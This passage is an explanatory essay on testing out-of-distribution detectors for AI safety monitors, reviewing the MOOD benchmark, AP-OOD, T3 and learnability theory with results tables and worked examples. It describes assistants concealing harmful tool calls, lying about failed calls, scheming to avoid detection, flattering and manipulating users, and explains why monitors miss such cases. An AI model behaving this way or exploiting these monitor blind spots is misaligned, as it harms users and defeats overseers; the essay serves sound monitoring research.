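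These accuracies are not comparable with AUROCs, because they also depend on whether the threshold still works on the new data. For example, with a threshold tuned on random tokens, the retailer's detector would be about 50% accurate on the held-out tasks, compared with 69% with the best possible threshold. The protocol of Shafaei and colleagues is therefore stricter than computing an AUROC on the third dataset, and closer to what an operator would experience. Reporting both shows whether a detector ranks the new inputs badly or only has its threshold in the wrong place.

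The choice of protocol can also change which detector looks best. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) presents a method with no settings to tune. The paper reports that this method beat existing ones under the three-dataset protocol, but reports only comparable or better results in conventional tests, where the competitors could tune on explicit OOD samples.

Tuning on a different type of OOD input from the one in the test prevents the inflated score, but it doesn't guarantee good settings. Roady and colleagues tuned ODIN on noise and tested it on photographs, and it did worse on Places than it would have without tuning. A tester can measure the leak directly by tuning the detector once on the test's type of input and once on other types, then reporting both results.

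Pretraining can inflate scores without any tuning, as may have happened with EVA02-L. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, warns of the same problem in pretrained models generally.

The retailer's engineers could tune the detector on random tokens and repeated text and keep the tool-using tasks for the final test. If they then adjust the detector in response to the result, those tasks become tuning data, and they need another held-out task family for the next test.

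## Held-out task families for language models

Holding out a task family is hard with a large language model because few people know what its training data contains. The retailer's monitor starts from a model pretrained on much of the web, which includes many refund disputes and logs of failed tool calls. Developers also often keep their training data private, as Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD*.

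A tester can still make a precise claim by stating which data exclude the task family. For a monitor, these could be the pretraining data, the labelled conversations used to train it to tell safe from unsafe, or the harmless conversations used to fit the detector's means and covariance. The engineers control only the last two, so the most they can claim is that neither set of conversations contains the family.

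Feng and colleagues can make this kind of claim because they restrict the training set. They argue that a collection of failures that today's guard models miss would soon be out of date, because developers would train the next generation on them. A restricted training set stays useful longer, since anyone can train a newer model on the same data and test it on the same failures. The drawback is that the results are for a monitor trained on narrower data than a commercial one.

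### Drawing the boundary of a family

The retailer's engineers could draw the boundary in several ways, and each tests a different claim:

| Boundary | What they leave out of training | What the monitor has still seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Every conversation about gift cards | Other products, in the same format |
| Format | Every conversation with a tool call | The same topics, without tools |
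| Skill | Every conversation in which the assistant adds up a bill | The same topics and tools |
| Kind of failure | Every conversation in which the assistant misreports a tool result | Tool results that it reports honestly |

The width of the held-out family also matters, as it did with dog breeds in ImageNet. CLINC150 is a public dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant. It has 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance, grouped into ten domains, such as banking. Holding out individual banking intents leaves similar requests in the training data, so it should make a harder test than holding out the whole banking domain.

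Leave-one-family-out testing repeats the exercise for every family:

1. Write down a rule for each family and sort the data by it.
2. Remove one family from everything, including the data for tuning and for setting the threshold.
3. Train the monitor and fit the detector on the rest.
4. Measure recall on the removed family, then put it back and remove the next.

Two task families that share a format or a cause should be held out together. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the monitor transfers from one family to the other.

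### Seven kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes a guard-model training set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A language model wrote responses with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful each response actually was. That score determined whether the label was safe or unsafe. A separate set of 533,620 general examples is used to train models to follow instructions.

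The first four of the seven test sets use prompts unlike those in training. In the other three, the prompts are familiar in kind and only the assistant's final response is unusual. The last column comes from a leakage audit, in which a language model judged whether sampled training conversations had the property meant to make the test set new.

| Test set | What happens | Conversations | Matches in guard-model training data |
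| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request, for example in a letter code | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | The assistant invents a tool or reports a failed call as a success | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant makes a harmful tool call and conceals it | 1,488 | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.6% |
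| Scheming | The assistant's visible reasoning shows a malicious plan and a wish to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user excessively | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling | The assistant steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% |

In one hidden-tool conversation, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant first emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone, then answers the question correctly.

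Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. Their published examples don't settle this, because they show test conversations that the judge rejected rather than training conversations that it accepted. Some of those rejections look right, such as that of a "sycophantic" reply that describes a recipe for parmesan puffs without any flattery. The judge rejected few test conversations overall, confirming at least 98% of the sample for every failure set except "controlling", where it confirmed 92.8%. Results on the controlling set therefore need the most caution, and the guard model also does best on that set. This could be because of leaked examples or because bad advice resembles the harmful responses in training.

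The researchers also looked for surface cues and found that the distributions of length and reading level overlap considerably between the training and test conversations. They don't report what AUROC either property would reach alone.

### Recall at 1% false alarms

The main experiment uses guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. To add a detector, Feng and colleagues compute

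$$S(x) = S_{\mathrm{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)$$

and choose the largest weight λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This avoids tuning on any of the seven failures. These are the shares of unsafe conversations flagged at a threshold that flags 1% of safe ID conversations:

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
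| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
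| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven OOD sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages cover all eight sets, including the familiar unsafe conversations. Recall on the seven OOD sets alone rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Both figures are lower than the published averages, but the gain is slightly larger, at 7.9 percentage points instead of 6.9.

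Almost all of that gain comes from four sets, with jailbreaks contributing the most. The recalls for missing tools, hidden tool calls and insecure code add up to 3.4% with the guard model alone and 3.5% with both detectors. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might be expected to help most on these three sets, because their prompts are unusual.

The size of the gain also depends on the false-alarm rate. At 0.5%, adding detectors raises the published average by 1 to 2 points. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises it by 12 points, from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, the same table gives slightly different values for both combinations that use Mahalanobis distance (43.1% and 44.8%), so a difference of a point or two between combinations means little.

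Adding detectors can help as much as using a far larger model. With both detectors, a guard model built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averages 29.9% over the seven sets, while one built on the 32-billion version averages 28.5% without them. Larger models don't always do better, though. Gemma's 27-billion version averages 33.3% with both detectors, less than the 9-billion version, and Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit the larger model.

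Two other approaches did worse overall. Taking the highest score from five guard models averaged 29.5%, because the models' outputs were too similar for disagreement to reveal anything. The researchers also asked instruction-tuned models to rate each conversation from 0 to 100. With five of the six base models, this caught nothing, because the models occasionally rated a safe conversation as very unsafe, and a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms was then too strict for any unsafe conversation to cross. With Gemma 2 9B, though, the ratings caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method.

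### Why the function-call failures get through

Perplexity misses most lies about function calls because it averages their few surprising tokens with many ordinary ones, whereas Feng and colleagues found that surprising tokens make up much of a flattering reply. Suppose a lie takes up 10 tokens, each with a loss 3 nats higher than usual. In a conversation of 300 tokens, the average loss rises by 10 × 3 / 300 = 0.1 nats. If the average losses of ordinary conversations have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the AUROC is only 0.59. In a 30-token reply scored alone, the same lie would raise the average by 1 nat, and the AUROC would be 0.99 if the standard deviation stayed the same.

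Adding perplexity reduced the recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%, a drop that dilution alone doesn't explain. Conversations with tool calls may be more predictable than ordinary ones, because function calls consist largely of fixed names and punctuation. Perplexity would then lower their combined score, as it does for repeated text.

Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay roughly on a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near that line, although people can easily see what is odd about them. If the network discards distinctions that training didn't require, as they suspect, a guard model trained only on successful function calls may not represent whether a call failed.

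Even when a network's activations preserve a distinction, the Mahalanobis score M(x) can obscure it by summing over all of them. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent activations, each following N(0,1) on ordinary conversations. M(x) averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A failed call that moves one activation by 3 adds only 9 to the score, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. A detector that used just that activation would reach 0.98, but its designers would have to know which activation to use. If training had shrunk the shift from 3 to 0.3, even that detector would reach only 0.58.

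The results above use activations from the last token, from which the guard model computes its verdict. Averaging activations over all tokens instead lowers recall on jailbreaks from 64.7% to 51.9% and on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 1.3%.

### Harmless Swahili and missing tools

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant lied about its tools. With the Swahili set as the out-of-distribution data, its AUROC would be at least 0.97, because the detection rate can't fall below 98.4% at higher false-alarm rates.

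The share of Swahili conversations flagged depends on the detector. The guard model flagged none on its own and 10.9% when combined with perplexity instead of Mahalanobis distance.

A simplified calculation helps explain why just 20 Swahili examples in the data for the Mahalanobis fit cut the false alarms to 7.6%. Suppose the Swahili conversations lie D standard deviations from the mean in one direction and make up a small share p of the data. Including them raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + pD², so their squared distance falls from D² to about

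$$\frac{D^2}{1+pD^2}$$

which can never exceed 1/p. With 20 examples among 40,000 and D = 100, it falls from 10,000 to about 1,700.

The correction left average recall on the failure sets unchanged at 44.8%, but none of those sets consists of harmful Swahili conversations. The added examples would make such conversations look more familiar too, so a developer would need to check whether the guard model can still recognise them.

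### Leaving out one failure at a time

Commercial guard models learn from many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and this variety might help them recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failure sets to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh. They compared the resulting model with a "union" of six guard models, each trained with a different one of the six sets added. The union flags a conversation if any of its models does. If the single model beats the union, the variety itself must have helped, since both learned from the same related failures.

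| Left-out failure | Original training set | Six other failures added | Union of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.2% | 68.6% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 30.7% | 28.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 40.7% | 23.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 81.6% | 58.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.5% | 90.7% |
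| Average | 31.3% | 51.8% | 47.0% |

The average in this test was 51.8% without an OOD detector, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Labelled examples of other failures helped more than novelty detection, but developers can only collect them for failures they already know about.

The result for missing tools shows why family boundaries matter. Adding hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools to 28.4%, while none of the other five sets raised it above 2.4%. A tester who counted hidden tool calls and missing tools as separate families would report that the monitor catches about 30% of a new kind of failure, when nearly all of that comes from adding the closely related hidden tool calls. The monitor may have learned to flag function calls in general. MOOD's only harmless OOD set is the Swahili one, so the results don't show how many harmless function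 calls the monitor would flag.

Each of the union's six models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The table therefore understates the performance of a single model that matches the union's recall while flagging only 1%. Even so, adding more varied sets did not reliably help. It improved recall on scheming for all six base models, but the largest Qwen model's recall on missing tools was 27.6% with only hidden tool calls added and 7.3% with all six sets.

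### Near and far domains in summarisation and translation

Older text benchmarks hold out a source or subject instead of a kind of failure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Jie Ren and colleagues trained a summarisation model on BBC news. They used articles from other news publishers as near-OOD inputs, and forum posts and chat transcripts as far-OOD inputs. They scored each input by either the perplexity of its summary or the Mahalanobis distance from its activations, averaged over tokens, to a Gaussian fitted to the training data. A relative version of the distance score subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text.

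Hofmann and colleagues repeated most of these tests with AP-OOD, a detector designed to avoid averaging over tokens. The table gives AUROCs from both teams:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit stories | Chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of summary (Ren and colleagues) | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis (Ren and colleagues) | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
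| Relative Mahalanobis (Ren and colleagues) | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis (Hofmann and colleagues) | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| AP-OOD (Hofmann and colleagues) | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Every method based on activations is close to perfect on chats. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROCs range from 0.42 to 0.98. These near-OOD articles also matter in practice, because the BBC model often summarised CNN stories as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this is easy for the model to predict, which may be one reason why perplexity did worse than chance on these articles.

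AP-OOD starts from an example in which averaging fails completely. Suppose each familiar text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them. AP-OOD instead gives token t, with activation vector z_t, the weight

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_s}}$$

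and adds up the weighted activations. Training chooses several vectors w so that familiar texts all give similar results, with a penalty that stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. With β = 1 and w = (1, 1), the two tokens of a familiar text have products w·z of 2 and −2, and the first gets 98% of the weight. The weighted sum of the products is 1.93. For an unfamiliar text, both products are 0, and so is the sum. With β = 0, all tokens count equally and the method can reduce to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

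At a 5% false-alarm rate, AP-OOD missed 12.9% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues call this miss rate "FPR95". They did not test AP-OOD on lies about function calls, where a long text also obscures the few informative tokens.

Translation was much harder. Both teams trained an English-to-French model on the same public collection and tested it on other kinds of text. These AUROCs are for scores computed from the model's translation:

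| OOD text | Perplexity (Ren and colleagues) | Perplexity (Hofmann and colleagues) | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.944 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.815 |
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.646 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.574 |

The two perplexity columns contradict each other on IT texts and subtitles. Hofmann and colleagues explain the good results by noting that a sentence has few correct translations, so high uncertainty probably means the input is out-of-distribution, whereas an article has many valid summaries. That reasoning applies equally to the other team's model, but perplexity did worse than chance there. The models differed in training length and method, but neither paper identifies the cause. A perplexity result from one translation model is therefore poor evidence about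 another.

None of the methods Ren and colleagues tried detected legal texts with an AUROC above 0.52. The legal test set was OOD by source and subject, but it shared 48.8% of its single words with the training data, the highest share of any test set.

AP-OOD had the best average in translation, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 70.4% of the unfamiliar texts. Its miss rate ranged from 26.4% on IT texts to 94.2% on the 2014 news texts.

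### Harmful prompts as unfamiliar prompts

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD detection as the whole safety filter. Its detector, T3, learns only from about 40,000 supposedly safe prompts and treats anything atypical as a possible threat. It passes each prompt through three networks that turn text into vectors, then computes four numbers from each vector's neighbours. Two measure whether the prompt lies close to safe reference prompts, and the other two count the reference prompts inside a ball around it. A second model, such as a one-class SVM, turns all these numbers into a score.

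These are the results for the one-class SVM version on nine of the test sets:

| Test set | Type of prompt | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyGuard HR | Workplace policy violations | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| OffensEval | Offensive social-media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | 0.968 | 16.7% |
| AdvBench | Attacks and harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
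| JailbreakBench | Attacks and harmful requests | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Attacks and harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Attacks and harmful requests | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | Attacks and harmful requests | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Attacks and harmful requests | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The harmless inputs were ordinary requests to an assistant, so offensive posts differed from them in genre as well as in harmfulness. Since none of the harmless inputs were social-media posts, T3 could have scored well on OffensEval by recognising that genre. Its lower scores on harmful requests, which are closer in form to the harmless inputs, fit this explanation.

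OR-Bench provides a better-matched test because its harmless and toxic prompts belong to one benchmark. The harmless prompts are requests that chatbots sometimes refuse by mistake. After Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 harmless prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.934, so it can do more than recognise genre. It would still flag 25% of the harmless prompts at the threshold that catches 95% of the toxic ones.

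Ganguly and colleagues found that their detector, T3, and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5 when the preferred answers in HH-RLHF were in-distribution and the rejected answers were OOD. The two answers often differ little, and they found that even the preferred ones contain profanity. On jailbreaks disguised as a student's questions, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98. They conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen set of safe examples. Their paper is inconsistent on this point, since one of its two lists of training sources includes HH-RLHF.

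A prompt's score also depends on the rest of the test set. T3 makes the ball around a new prompt just large enough to contain a fixed number of other test prompts. In a batch of near-identical insults, the ball is tiny and contains no safe prompts. The same insult among ordinary customer messages has a larger ball, which may contain several safe prompts. Removing the two numbers that use this ball raised the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four test sets. The published figures may therefore not hold for an operator who scores prompts one at a time or in mostly harmless batches.

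T3's AUROC also stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as a sign that harmful content looks alike in every language. But the safe prompts came from one general collection, with no matching harmless set for each language. A detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language, as the Mahalanobis monitor nearly did with Swahili, could produce the same stable scores. Testing T3 on harmless Japanese or Turkish prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

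## What a passed test says about inputs nobody tested

Suppose the retailer's engineers improve their detector and test it on seven held-out task families. They count a family as passed if the detector flags at least 80% of its conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and all seven pass. They would now like to tell their managers that OOD detection works. That claim rests on an argument:

1. The detector separated the tested OOD inputs from ordinary conversations.
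2. The tested inputs represent the unfamiliar inputs that customers will send.
3. Therefore, the detector will flag the unfamiliar inputs that customers send.

Premise 1 looks like a plain report of the results, provided neither surface cues nor tuning leakage produced them. But it holds only for the exact network the engineers tested.

### Ten seeds, ten results

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 ten times. They changed only the random seed, which among other things sets the network's initial weights. Accuracy hardly moved, with a mean of 93% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The AUROCs of some detectors moved a great deal:

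| Detector | House numbers: mean AUROC | Gap between best and worst seed | CIFAR-100: mean AUROC | Gap between best and worst seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.768 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.241 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.783 | 0.230 | 0.639 | 0.215 |
| Max-Logit | 0.844 | 0.048 | 0.877 | 0.013 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.858 | 0.033 | 0.859 | 0.013 |

On house numbers, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked anywhere from first to last of seven, depending on the seed. The three logit-based detectors were much steadier. On CIFAR-100, they took the first three places in the same order with every seed.

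Softmax confidence was not steady in every experiment, though. Szyc and his co-authors also trained BERT, a small language model, to sort news articles into three categories, and used a fourth category as OOD data. Over eight seeds, the AUROC of softmax confidence varied by 0.36, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points.

Their explanation is that a classifier needs only a boundary between its classes, which training finds reliably. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores depend on the shape of the whole distribution of activations. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the detectors had to estimate that shape in about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class.

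Testing on more images would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers redrew 10,000 OOD images from the same collection 100 times, AUROC varied by only about 0.01. A confidence interval based on the number of test images therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about how a retrained network would perform.

Published rankings are affected too. In the benchmark results that Szyc and colleagues collected, the best detector led the second best by 0.001 to 0.025, far less than some detectors gained or lost when the seed changed. They also cite Tajwar and colleagues (2021) and the first OpenOOD benchmark for the finding that no detector consistently beats the others.

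The engineers can reasonably reply that they will deploy one particular network and have tested that one. Premise 1 is then true, but they have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the monitor. Starting from a large pretrained model might reduce the variation, although BERT was pretrained too.

### Seven families out of how many?

Premise 2 concerns the families that the engineers did not test. Suppose they could list every unfamiliar task family that customers might bring, and had drawn their seven at random from this long list. If a share p of all families would pass, the probability that n randomly drawn families all pass is pⁿ. With p = 0.65, seven passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. The 95% lower bound on p after n passes and no failures is therefore

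$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Families tested, all passed | Lower bound on the share that would pass |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

After seven passes out of seven, up to 35% of the untested families could still fail. A single failure costs a lot at this sample size, since six passes out of seven would lower the bound to 48%. To reach 95% with one failure, the engineers would need 92 passes out of 93. (MOOD's seven families would give a bound of 23% even with a pass mark of 50% recall, because the Gemma 2 9B monitor with both detectors passed only four of them.)

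A pass also doesn't mean the detector catches everything in a family. If at least 65% of families have a recall of 80% or more, the average recall over all families could be as low as 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. Collecting thousands more conversations from the same seven families would estimate each family's recall more precisely, but would not raise the 65% bound.

Related families weaken the bound. If two of the seven always pass or fail together, as two families that involve tool calls might, the engineers have effectively made six draws and the bound falls to 61%. If the seven share only three underlying causes, it falls to 37%.

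The assumption of random sampling is harder to satisfy. Testers can only include families they have thought of, and the people who built the monitor have probably thought of many of the same ones, so the true share could be well below 65%. A tester who looks for hard families may instead underestimate the share.

The share of families that would pass is also different from the share of conversations that come from those families. Suppose 95% of families would pass, but one of the failing families concerns a payment method that the retailer introduces next month. That family could account for most of the unfamiliar conversations that month.

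The engineers could object that they know more about their detector than how many tests it passed. For perplexity and random tokens, the earlier proof makes sampling unnecessary. A similar proof for unfamiliar inputs in general would make premise 2 unnecessary.

### Why there is no general guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigate when such a guarantee is possible. They consider a collection of pairs, each with an ID and an OOD distribution. The algorithm is trained on examples only from the ID distribution. OOD detection is learnable for the collection if a single algorithm, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class on every pair. The number of examples it needs must not depend on the pair.

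"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable when the collection includes all possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, as long as the class of detectors offers more than one way of dividing inputs into ID and OOD. The problem comes from inputs that both distributions produce.

Suppose 20% of ordinary conversations and 20% of conversations from a new source are requests for a receipt, and all other conversations are easy to tell apart. If a share π of incoming conversations is OOD, a detector that flags receipt requests as OOD makes errors on 0.2(1 − π) of all conversations, while one that ignores them makes errors on 0.2π. Flagging them is better only if most incoming conversations are OOD. The training data contain no information about π, so no algorithm can make the right choice for every π.

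*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on π. For example, suppose half of all ordinary messages are delivery questions and half are refund requests, and a faulty app sends either only delivery questions or only refund requests. A detector that scores delivery questions higher has an AUROC of 0.75 for the first fault and 0.25 for the second. These values are swapped for a detector that scores refund requests higher, and both are 0.5 for one that scores the two types equally. The ID data are the same for both faults, so every algorithm falls at least 0.25 short of the best possible AUROC for one of them, however many examples it sees.

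Receipt requests and delivery questions are hardly unfamiliar, so it may seem unfair to count them. If no input can come from both sources, a perfect detector exists. But the algorithm may have no way of finding it. Take 2N possible messages and assign half of them at random to the ID source and the other half to the OOD source. After seeing n different ID messages, the algorithm can recognise those n and has to guess about the rest, so its expected AUROC is

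$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{2N}$$

With N = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.505.

The theorem of Fang and colleagues for non-overlapping sources has more conditions. The class of scoring functions must be able to single out any input as the least familiar. It must also have a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how many different rankings the class can produce. AUROC is then not learnable if the number of possible inputs is at least

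$$(28d+14)\,\log(14d+7)$$

For d = 1,000,000,000, this is less than a trillion inputs, whereas there are roughly 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens.

The 2022 paper also proves that detection is learnable with a large enough network if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital inputs, and the sources don't overlap. But the guarantee includes cases like the random halves, in which the algorithm has to see a large part of all possible messages, which is more than any retailer will collect.

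### What a gap between the sources changes

Random halves are unrealistic because similar messages usually come from the same source. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined which regularities are enough to help. They found that a gap between ID and OOD inputs is enough, but that non-overlap alone is not, even if the number of examples may differ from one ID-OOD pair to the next. If every possible OOD input lies more than a distance τ from every possible ID input, the detector can flag any input that is more than τ from all its training examples. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the ID region.

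This is a nearest-neighbour detector with the threshold at τ. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable for non-overlapping sources if the densities of either the ID or the OOD distributions can't change too abruptly.

If the ID inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 10τ, the detector needs at least 32 examples to cover it in two dimensions, but more than 10^100 in 100 dimensions. The guarantee is practical only if the ID inputs occupy a much smaller part of the space, as real conversations probably do.

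Fang and colleagues also found that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions. They suggest that near-OOD detection may not be, because the ID and OOD distributions may overlap. They leave the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question.

The theorems rule out the claim that a detector will flag any input from a different source, but they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular task family. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that methods may succeed in practice because the benchmarks have helpful properties such as separation, which would explain how a detector can do well in tests without being generally reliable. To rely on premise 2, the engineers would need evidence that future conversations have the same properties.

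### The wrong-question objection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the methods themselves. Low softmax confidence means that the classifier is unsure of its label, and a large Mahalanobis distance means that the activations are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and the paper argues that no small adjustment can fix this.

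A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.537. The network could tell cats from vehicles without any feature that separates cats from dogs.

Confidence can also be misleadingly low when a familiar input is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes the classifier unsure even though the photographs are ID. Scores based on confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of the OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate across 14 classifiers and three OOD sets.

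The researchers trained a linear classifier on labeled activations from both ID and OOD images to find out whether better scores could help. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those activations. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because a detector need not be linear. Suppose an activation follows N(0,1) on ID inputs and has the same mean but three times the standard deviation on OOD inputs. A linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, but scoring inputs by their distance from the mean gives 0.80. Some of the failures are also less clear-cut. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but that category is contaminated with zebras.

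A second experiment casts more doubt on premise 2. The researchers kept only the directions of the activations that best separated ImageNet from a given OOD set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But for one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on the iNaturalist plants. Someone building a detector would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing the right directions.

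Showing the network examples of unfamiliar inputs didn't remove this dependence. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "other" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier assigned new images of bottles and cans to "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

One proposal is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' theorem, this probability increases with the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID), so it depends on the unknown OOD distribution. The proposal's own one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. The ID data follow N(0,1) and the OOD data follow N(2,1). Scoring each input by x gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible, while scoring it by its distance from 0 gives 0.86. If the OOD data had followed N(−2,1) instead, the first score would have had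 an AUROC of 0.08 and the second still 0.86. Someone who doesn't know which way the data will shift could sensibly prefer the second score, even though it measures distance from the ID mean rather than the probability that an input is OOD.

The retailer's detector may therefore still be useful, but the objection suggests that it will fail on inputs that are novel in features the monitor had no reason to learn. Passing tests on seven families that differ from the training data in features the monitor did learn would be no evidence about those inputs.

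### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, confidence scores missed 95% to 96% of the OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, about as many as random scores would miss. But the task is the same as in the training data, and the model may well have judged many of the pairs correctly, so an operator might not want alarms for those.

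One response is to judge a detector by whether it catches the model's errors. Dadalto and colleagues argue that practitioners should concentrate on shifts that harm a model's predictions and ignore the harmless ones. A detector can find every unfamiliar input and still miss most errors. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations are unfamiliar, and the monitor mislabels 20% of these and 1% of the others. It then makes 20 + 99 = 119 errors a day. A perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1, flags only the 100 unfamiliar conversations. It catches 20 of the 119 errors (17%), and its other 80 alarms are for conversations the monitor labelled correctly. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.58.

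By the same numbers, staff who read 100 flagged conversations find 20 errors, compared with about one in 100 ordinary conversations, so unfamiliarity is worth measuring. The two evaluations agree on inputs from entirely new categories because any answer the model gives is wrong, as when a food classifier labels a selfie as a dish.

Correct labels can also be luck. A guard model trained only on successful function calls may label every failed call "safe", which is right when the assistant admits the failure and wrong when it lies about it. An error-based test would count an alarm on an honest conversation as false, even though the guard model can't distinguish honest conversations from dishonest ones. A test of unfamiliarity would count alarms on both as correct.

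Error-based evaluation has the same problem with premise 2. The engineers can count errors only on conversations they have collected and labelled, so the monitor's error rate on an untested family is as uncertain as the detector's recall.

### The claim that survives

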